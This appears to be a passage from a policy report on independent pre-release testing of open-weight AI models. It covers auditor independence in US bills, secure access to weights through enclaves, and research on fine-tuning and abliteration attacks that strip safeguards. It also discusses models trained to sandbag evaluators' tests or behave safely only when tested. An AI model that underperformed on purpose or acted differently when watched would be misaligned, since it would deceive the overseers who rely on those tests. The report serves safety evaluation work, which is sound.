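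The bill's rules on money are less complete. For the annual audits that large developers must commission, it forbids developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. For IVOs, which examine the biggest companies, it leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department, which must require IVOs to disclose their funding and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. But the bill doesn't itself stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a critical report. The Gujarat reform removed this pressure on auditors.

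Two other provisions would make it harder to hide a bad result. The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before the government saw it. Congress's audit office would also report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, thinks participation should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, but concedes that a competitive market "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one".

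### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI draft avoids the problem of paid auditors because the evaluators inside each company would work for the government, Hashim and colleagues report. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of SAFE's sponsors, describes the aim as "an outside set of eyes" in an announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office.

A resident evaluator could follow a model through training, learn how the company's systems work and begin testing before the developer has set a release date. An IVO that reviews a company twice a year would have to catch up each time. Because MONITOR ties release to approval, a favourable report would matter far more to a developer than it would under FRONTIER. If developers could choose the IVO, they would have a stronger reason to look for a lenient one.

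*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, an approach modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work. Inspectors who work beside the same people for years can start to see things the company's way. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at each power plant. The proposed examiners would need a similar rule.

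Permanent on-site government teams suit a few large companies better than the full range of open-weight publishers. Government could keep a team at Meta or OpenAI, but a permanent team would make little sense at a university group that publishes a model every two years. A visiting team, or a laboratory that the regulator assigns, would serve smaller developers better.

Government testing is also more exposed to politics. When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, it added the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A testing body with that task may find it awkward to report that an American model is dangerous. More simply, officials can keep an institute from finding a problem by not sending it the model, and the White House's August framework reportedly exempts US open-weight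 models. An administration could also use tests to delay a company it disliked.

Licensing private laboratories doesn't remove this pressure, because government can still reward or punish the licence holders. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the official who would write the licensing rules. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint that official. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences, but their advice would not be binding. The earlier June draft concentrated power in CAISI, which would both evaluate AI systems and license the private evaluators, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. An agency in that position knows enough to judge a laboratory's work, but it may also favour laboratories that share its methods.

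The split arrangement is probably the best fit for open-weight models. Government would run the tests that require secret information, and the regulator would assign private laboratories to run the rest, so that developers could not choose their own examiners. No bill now before Congress clearly sets up this combination.

### What CDT, AVERI and OpenAI want from assessors

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) would judge an assessment system by whether it examines how AI is most likely to cause serious harm, covers the harms that most affect people, and protects the public more than AI companies. An open-weight mandate that accepted a paperwork review would fail on the last point, because the developer could still advertise the approval. The audit duty in Illinois's SB 315 is narrow. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the bill requires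 outside auditors to verify that companies follow their own safety policies, so a company with a weak policy could pass.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit that develops standards for auditing AI companies but does not sell audits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, which ranks four levels of audit by how much confidence they justify. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for auditors to have no commercial conflicts of interest and to have secure access to information that companies don't publish.

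Continuous checking matters less for open-weight models after release, but evaluators need to be harder to deceive. The developer might give them a different checkpoint from the one it later publishes, or withhold results from its own tests. An evaluator who relied on the company's word would discover this only after release, when the weights can't be recalled.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of a particular activity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Assessors would check whether the evidence supports each safety case, whether staff kept to its conditions, and whether training rewards a model for deceiving people or getting round restrictions. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide the work according to their expertise. It would give them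 grey-box access to test its safeguards, including against jailbreaks.

Several of these ideas would suit a mandate. A safety case for an open-weight release would require the developer to state its assumptions, such as how much retraining it expects an attacker to do, and an outsider could then test them. Grey-box access would fit less well, because OpenAI designed it for safeguards that mostly operate outside the weights of its closed models.

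OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish, and the right to request redactions. This is ordinary computer security practice for a closed service, where early publication would help attackers. With open weights, the developer can use the same period to fix the model before release, provided that it can't release the weights in the meantime. The company also supports a legal requirement for outside review. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), one of its top executives endorsed the FRONTIER plan. But Fathom notes that OpenAI's own blueprint would let developers hire their own auditors, without the conflict-of-interest protections of a government licence.

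### Why evaluators need to talk to the developer's staff

An evaluator with full access to a model may still not know what to look for. The developer's researchers know which tests produced odd results, which earlier checkpoint behaved differently, and which safeguards they doubt. A dispute at OpenAI has shown how exposed conversations between researchers and evaluators can be.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers rejected this and accused the company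 of putting its own interests before safety.

Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. Without seeing the messages to METR and the policies in question, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers disclosed something they should have kept secret or OpenAI punished legitimate contact. Either way, employees at other companies might now hesitate to answer evaluators candidly.

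Companies have secrets that an evaluator doesn't need, and a leak of weights or security details could be dangerous. A statute could reduce the uncertainty by specifying what staff may share with an evaluator and through which secure channel, and by protecting them from dismissal when they use it. FRONTIER's access rule covers part of this by requiring a very large developer to give its IVO access to personnel on request, and requiring the IVO to disclose any material limit on that access in its report. But the IVO has to know whom to ask for, and the most useful warning may come from an employee it doesn't know about. A government evaluator working at the developer's offices would have more chances to meet that employee, who would still need the same legal protection before speaking freely.

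## How can evaluators get unreleased weights without leaking them?

Evaluators need the model's weights, which are easy to copy. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its new model LLaMA, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, attribute the leak to human and technical errors and weak protection. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is 3% with three recipients and 63% with 100.

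Evaluators can test a model on the developer's own machines, which avoids handing out copies, but the developer then controls the machines and may see the tests. For a model whose weights will soon be public anyway, it is probably better to put a single guarded copy in a government facility and have private laboratories bring their tests there.

### What each form of access allows

| Form of access | Tests it permits | What the developer could lose | What the evaluator could lose |
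|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Question sets and jailbreaks | Answers that help a rival train an imitation | Test questions |
| Querying it without safeguards | The same questions, put to a model that does not refuse | The same, plus harmful answers | Test questions |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's interface | Retraining, within limits the developer sets | Harmful answers and details of weaknesses | Test questions and training examples |
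| Work on the developer's premises | Potentially all unclassified tests | Trade secrets, and the weights if a visitor copies them | Anything loaded onto the developer's machines |
| Secure enclave | Question sets and some study of the model's internals, with fine-tuning untried in the published pilots | Whatever the agreed outputs reveal, and the weights if the chip's protection fails | Little, unless the chip's protection fails |
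| Transfer to a government facility | All tests, including classified ones | The weights, and any altered versions | Little |

The most limited form of access is black-box access, where evaluators can only query a model on the developer's servers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain why this misses so many problems in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A model accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. They also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it, which is a serious problem with open weights because users can leave the filters out.

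*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It carries less risk than deeper access, works for any kind of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage applies mostly to closed models, because some users of an open-weight model will retrain it, and querying the original can't show how the retrained version would behave.

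Black-box access at least leaks little that an open-weight developer needs to protect. Rivals can use a closed model's answers to train an imitation, as OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing in 2025, but they have little reason to imitate a model they will soon be able to download.

A developer can go further and let evaluators query a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this helps evaluators estimate the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps them tell a refusal from an inability. For open-weight models, testing the helpful-only version is an easy way to preview what users will have once someone removes the safeguards. But evaluators have to trust the developer to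 supply the right version, and that version won't have skills that an attacker could add by training it on new material.

Fine-tuning through the developer's interface deals with part of that problem. The evaluator uploads training examples, the developer's machines adjust a copy of the model, and the evaluator prompts the adjusted copy. Casper and colleagues describe a broader version called "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. This would allow almost every test that a full copy allows. However, the evaluator's most sensitive material, such as examples chosen to teach a model about dangerous viruses, would end up on the developer's machines. A developer's ordinary fine-tuning service might also reject such examples, so a rule would have to require the developer to accept them.

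Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model as the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls. Their study, which Google supported, covers only closed models. Evaluators testing open weights can change a separate copy and delete it afterwards, so the concern shifts from tampering towards theft of that copy, which the evaluators will have made dangerous on purpose.

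Evaluators can also work in the developer's building, as government staff would under the SAFE AI draft. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including escorts, staff screening, accounts that deactivate automatically, and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. The weights stay in place, but the developer keeps control of the computers, and evaluators who visit several companies may carry ideas from one to another.

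If the developer instead sends a full copy of the weights to a government facility, evaluators can run any test, including classified ones, without the developer watching. However, the facility then has to protect the full weights from theft.

Deep access is of limited use without enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat time as part of access and consider more than 20 working days generous. An evaluator who has the full weights for four days might well learn less than one who has a good interface for a month.

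One paper interprets the EU Code of Practice's requirement that outside evaluators get "appropriate" access. It matches black-box access to the code's "best practice", grey-box access to its "state of the art", and white-box access to its "more innovative" processes. Under this reading, a signatory could publish weights after black-box testing and argue that it had complied. The paper also suggests white-box access when the decision to deploy depends on the results, as it would under any mandate that can stop a release.

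### How an enclave session works

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer in which a program can use data that the computer's owner can't read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory. Anthropic explains in a paper on running models in enclaves that even the operating system can't read this memory, and that the usual debugging tools don't work inside the enclave.

In 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners used an enclave to let outsiders test a closed model. They included OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, and AVERI. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the method, which works roughly like this:

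1. The developer or the evaluator rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. Whoever does so gains one privilege, the ability to switch it off.
2. The machine takes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The chip signs the list of hashes with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer burned into it. This signed list is the hardware attestation.
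3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature, confirm that the list is fresh, and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use. If anything differs, they send nothing.
4. The developer sends the weights through an encrypted channel that only this enclave can open. In a common variation, the developer stores the encrypted weights on the machine beforehand and releases only the key at this point. The evaluator sends the test questions in the same way.
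5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either side may hide parts of its code if a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the agreed outputs to the agreed recipient. These might be full answers or only a score.
7. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory.

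It took several years for the method to be used on a real model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al.) describes a 2024 trial in which OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI replaced the secrets with public material, namely the 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Both sides could check a shared log of every action. The session took 28 minutes. The transfer and the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

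In the 2026 pilot, AVERI tested Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects from chemical weapons to self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights and Google DeepMind never saw the questions or answers.

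That secrecy depended partly on trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them, and in this case the cloud provider was also the developer. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, that outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, and that AVERI accepted some Google code it couldn't fully inspect. A mandate could remove part of the problem by requiring someone other than the developer to host the enclave. The host would also need good physical security. In October 2025, academics used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from Intel server machines, which took physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment.

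Model size is another limit. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would fit, but DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and would need at least nine such chips at one byte per parameter, not counting the memory needed for retraining. Trask and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as the next step, but the 2024 trial's report warns that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal details of the model.

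Researchers have begun to study the internal activity of models in enclaves as well as their answers. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts enclaves, reports that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain used its service to run a UK AISI tool for this purpose. Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33–38%, compared with less than 5% for ordinary use of an enclave. That is acceptable for a test lasting a few days. But none of these trials fine-tuned a model, and open weights most need a test that retrains the model as an attacker would.

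### Why evaluators have secrets too

A developer that sees the test questions may accidentally include them in the training data for its next model, which then scores well because it has seen the answers. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare it to a student glimpsing an exam paper in advance.

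*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on particular capability tests, or to behave safely only on the tasks it expects evaluators to set. A legal mandate would make this more tempting, because failing the evaluation might stop a release. For example, a developer that learned which virology questions the evaluator uses could train its model to get them wrong. The model could then pass while keeping most of the underlying knowledge, and someone who downloaded it could recover that knowledge with a little retraining.

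Some test questions are dangerous to disclose. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may reveal which steps are hardest, and a government won't put classified questions on a company's server. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) therefore look for safeguards that protect evaluators as well as the developer's data.

Developers usually offer contracts and promises not to record the questions. They may well keep them, but an evaluator can't easily check. Enclaves replace some of the trust this requires with a technical check and can also prove which model the evaluator tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed results in a public registry so that users can confirm they are using the audited model. This would be simpler with open weights, because anyone could hash the downloaded files and compare the result with the registry.

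Evaluators who hold the weights don't need an enclave to keep their questions secret, because they can run the model on their own machines. They already do this with published models. Closed developers resist handing over weights because the weights are valuable and will stay private. An open-weight developer is about to publish its weights, so it has a much weaker objection to sharing them a few weeks early.

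### What secrecy is worth when publication is weeks away

Unlike a closed model, an open-weight model is meant to become public, so the damage from a leak during testing depends mainly on what the test would have found.

A hypothetical example shows how much leaks could reduce the benefit of testing. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, 50 are too dangerous to publish, and the tests catch all 50. Suppose also that each model has a 2% chance of leaking while evaluators hold it. On average, 20 models would leak, of which 19 would be acceptable models due for release within weeks and one would be dangerous. Without the tests, developers would have released all 50 dangerous models, so the leaks reduce the scheme's benefit by about 2%.

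This calculation treats a leak as equal to publication. A leak could be less harmful if few people find the files, or more harmful if a thief keeps the model private and uses it before defenders have it. A stolen copy that evaluators have retrained may be worse than anything the developer planned to publish. The calculation also assumes that developers would have published all 50 dangerous models. Some developers would have withheld a model after their own tests, and in those cases lending the weights to evaluators creates a risk that did not exist before.

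Nobody knows before the test which models are dangerous, so evaluators have to guard every copy as if the finding will be adverse, even when the release date is close. If the evaluator clears the model, its copy needs protection only until the weights are released. After an adverse finding, the copy is as sensitive as a closed model's weights until comparable models are public. The evaluator should delete it, or keep it in secure storage if a retest is likely.

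Commercial secrecy matters less, because a rival who gets the weights two weeks early gains only two weeks. But training data, internal test results and the helpful-only version usually stay private even after release. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of background "outside-the-box" and argue that it helps auditors design better tests. Developers can reasonably insist on showing such material only in a supervised room, even when they hand over the weights.

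### How secure an evaluator should be

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, defines five levels of security. At level 1, an organisation can stop amateurs. At level 2, it can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and at level 3, criminal groups and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand the most capable states' routine operations, and level 5 their top-priority operations.

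Thieves will target whoever guards the model least well, so if a developer at security level 3 shares its weights with a laboratory at level 2, the laboratory becomes the better target. A law could require evaluators to match the developer's security, but that standard would be too low when a careless developer builds a dangerous model. Basing the requirement on the model's likely abilities would make more sense, with perhaps level 3 for any full copy of the weights and level 4 for a model that may lead the field in hacking or biology.

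Few private laboratories could meet level 4, and each one that tried would hold another copy of the weights. If they all ran their tests at one government facility, that facility could hold the only outside copy and concentrate its spending on security. The laboratories could still write their own tests and reach their own conclusions. Developers may fear that the government would keep the model or use it for hacking. The government's advantage from early access ends when a model that passes is published, but it could last much longer after an adverse finding, which is another reason for a strict rule on deleting copies. A foreign developer might refuse to send weights to another country's government, so an enclave on neutral territory would suit it better.

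Legislators have no agreed standard to adopt. As of May 2026, Hurel and colleagues had found no shared international framework for outside access. They recommend checking an evaluator's security before giving it access, logging its sessions, closing its accounts automatically and requiring it to report breaches. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* names weight theft as a threat and describes a joint research programme that includes UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. In the US, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

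### What the bills let evaluators demand

FRONTIER doesn't make clear whether an evaluator can demand the weights. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a very large developer must give its IVO access on request to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. The clause doesn't mention weights. An IVO could argue that weights count as systems or information. The developer could reply that an IVO's job is to review the company's practices, which doesn't require a copy of the model.

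Another part of the bill does mention weights, and would stop states from requiring developers to provide them for outside assessment. The July text would therefore take that power from the states without clearly giving it to anyone else.

The developer may impose reasonable security rules on an IVO if they are "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". The bill allows more reasons for such rules in the yearly compliance audits of large developers, including cybersecurity, national security and public safety. It also lets those developers insist on review at their own premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The narrower IVO provision suits open weights badly, because weights that a company is about to publish won't be a trade secret for long, and an IVO could challenge strict handling rules as broader than necessary. The better reason for strict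 handling is that the model may turn out to be dangerous, but the IVO provision doesn't include public safety.

The IVO must report any material limit on its access, so officials would learn if a developer had let it question the model but not fine-tune it. This gives a company under continuous review a reason to cooperate, but with open weights, a report that arrives after publication is too late to fix an inadequate test. A mandate would have to require the evaluator to report the refusal immediately, and treat the test as incomplete until the developer allowed the access.

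FRONTIER's exemption for models shared for evaluation makes it easy to give evaluators the weights, but it doesn't limit the number of recipients or set a standard for how well they must protect the weights. Meta's distribution of LLaMA to researchers might have qualified for the exemption.

A developer with good reason to believe that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The bill doesn't require an IVO that loses a copy to tell the developer, or require licence applicants to explain their security. The Commerce Department could add both requirements in its licensing rules. It should also clarify the rule that IVOs keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that make evaluators destroy data, and nobody should have to store a dangerous model that long.

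The 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal is much clearer about access. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to give the Energy Department weights, code, training data and design details on request. The department runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, so it could test a large model on its own machines. It would have to attack the model at least as hard as it expects real users to, and arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. The two senators knew the risk of sharing weights, and had written to Mark Zuckerberg in June 2023 about the LLaMA leak.

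Penalties also differ. Under FRONTIER, a very large developer could be fined up to $30 million for refusing access for the 30 days before a release. A company with billions in revenue might accept that fine to publish on time. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, in addition to its bar on release.

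## Why would evaluators fine-tune the model before judging it?

An evaluator who has the weights can test the model as the developer plans to publish it, or first retrain it as an attacker might. Retraining takes longer, costs more, and leaves the evaluator with a more dangerous model than the developer sent. The argument for doing it anyway is that users of an open-weight model can make the same changes, so the published version is only one of the versions people will use.

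### Why testing the published version gives only a lower bound

Users can fine-tune an open-weight model, connect it to a web browser, or modify it in other ways that may make it better at a dangerous task. A test of the published version measures only how well the model performs without these changes. The best performance a determined user can get may be higher than the test result, but it can't be lower, because the user can always leave the model unchanged.

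*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if nobody modified the model, testing would give only a lower bound on how harmful its behavior could be, because evaluators can't try every possible prompt.

A model can score very differently before and after fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, which included a set of long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat. The safety-trained model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the baseline for human experts was about 20%. After OpenAI fine-tuned the model, it beat the experts. A regulator who had seen only the first score might have concluded that the model was no help with biological weapons.

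Developers have often published weights without testing for the effects of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or its internal activity. Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include it, according to Che and colleagues. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers thoroughly measured dangerous abilities after removing the safeguards. Tse and colleagues now call adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. They also want developers to consider other changes that users make, such as compressing a model or merging it with another.

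### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. It imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training systems and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to 0% without harming its general abilities. It then trained the model further in biology, where the model could use a web browser, and separately in hacking.

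Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the rest. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already did as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss did before retraining. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group reviewed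 the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High capability level in biology or hacking, and OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

Retraining barely helped with hacking. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and no version of the model could break into a simulated computer network without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed. The tested model also dates from 2025, a year before GLM-5.3 outscored leading closed models at finding software flaws.

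OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to bring out its dangerous capabilities but did not do the same to the rival models, which probably made the release look riskier by comparison than it was. Other limits of the test could have made it look safer. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who improved on any of these could get more from the model, so even an expensive fine-tuning test gives only a lower bound on what the model could do, though a much more useful one than a test without fine-tuning.

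### Can a developer make safeguards that survive retraining?

Developers could avoid much of this trouble if they could permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Che and colleagues tested eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to do this, on a small Llama 3 model. They produced 65 versions and tested each against five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model. The table shows results for four of the unlearning methods on a multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant biology, where guessing scores 25%.

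| Version of the model | Score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality before attack (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection for unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
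| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting left the knowledge in the model. Fine-tuning brought it back within 16 training steps (small adjustments to the weights), using no more than 128 examples, and in some cases a single step recovered much of it. An evaluator who only wrote prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting worked.

Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of what new jailbreaks might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well as UK AISI's secret prompt attacks on 60. Fine-tuning can therefore help evaluators estimate what users could do with prompts alone, although all 65 versions came from a single small model.

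TAR's protection survived this experiment, but the protected model could barely hold a conversation. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) had introduced TAR as the first strong defence against fine-tuning. The method simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make those attacks less effective. A second training objective is meant to preserve ordinary abilities. After up to 26 different attacks, the protected model averaged 35% on the biology test, compared with 61% to 66% for other defences. Across biology, chemistry and hacking, the protection lowered general-knowledge scores by about 11 points. The paper acknowledges that TAR was less reliable against cheap forms of fine-tuning that change only a small part of the model.

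Later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR's durability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises their findings and those of Che and colleagues, reporting that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning attacks and made the model less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks.

Work published in 2026 has been just as discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with up to 40 variations of each attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, an attack can produce a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to give useful help. When the researchers dropped the condition, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

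Harmful answers were graded from 0 to 1, and all 21 models could be pushed above 0.74. Most of the models were small, but in preliminary tests a model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93. None of the defences tested withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

How effective a defence looked depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence to cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but every version of that defence left the score at 0.82 or higher against the full attack. A developer who chose the weaker attack could honestly report a success, so an outside evaluator needs to be free to choose a stronger one.

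Some attacks don't involve training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defences, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is supposed to make a model fall apart when someone fine-tunes it for harm. They used "abliteration", which edits out a model's tendency to refuse. On one set of harmful requests, it raised SEAM's compliance rate from 2% to 73% and TAR's from 5% to 26%. These rates count a request as successful if any of 96 attempts worked, but for SEAM, ten well-chosen attempts did almost as well. A law that required only fine-tuning could therefore miss an easier attack. A July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, recommends testing resistance to abliteration before an open release.

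*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a newer defence that does resist malicious fine-tuning, assuming the attacker does not delete, bypass or replace a small part of the model that the developer has locked. Someone who holds a fully open model is free to do all three.

### Can developers leave the knowledge out from the start?

Filtering the training data has produced better results. O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from UK AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Screening that used a second AI model to check suspicious documents took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

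The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend at least 10,000 times as much. The experiment shows that filtering can defeat a cheap attack that would undo most other safeguards, but it doesn't show that filtering would stop a well-funded attacker.

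The filtered models could still use dangerous information from the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. A second defence, circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person able to find the passage could also read it without help, so the model may add little. An evaluator should still test the model with a search tool, since most users will have one.

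Filtering had less encouraging results at OpenAI, which roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the training of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because halving the text on a subject is very different from removing nearly all of it. Casper and colleagues conclude from the wider research that the effects of filtering last best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for attitudes such as a willingness to refuse. They consider it an open question whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

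Experiments in 2026 disagree about how well filtering training data will last as models improve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, although the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained a model to be bad at the filtered subject, medicine. At one billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone.

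In one experiment in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), by contrast, researchers filtered most of the code written in Rust, a programming language, out of the training data of a model with seven billion parameters, then trained the model on unfiltered data. By the time it had closed nine-tenths of the accuracy gap, it had read only 18% as much Rust as an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. A model that already knows other programming languages apparently learns a missing one quickly. This may be less true of isolated facts about viruses, which a model can't work out from general skill. But if it holds for dangerous subjects, filtering will be least effective for the most capable models.

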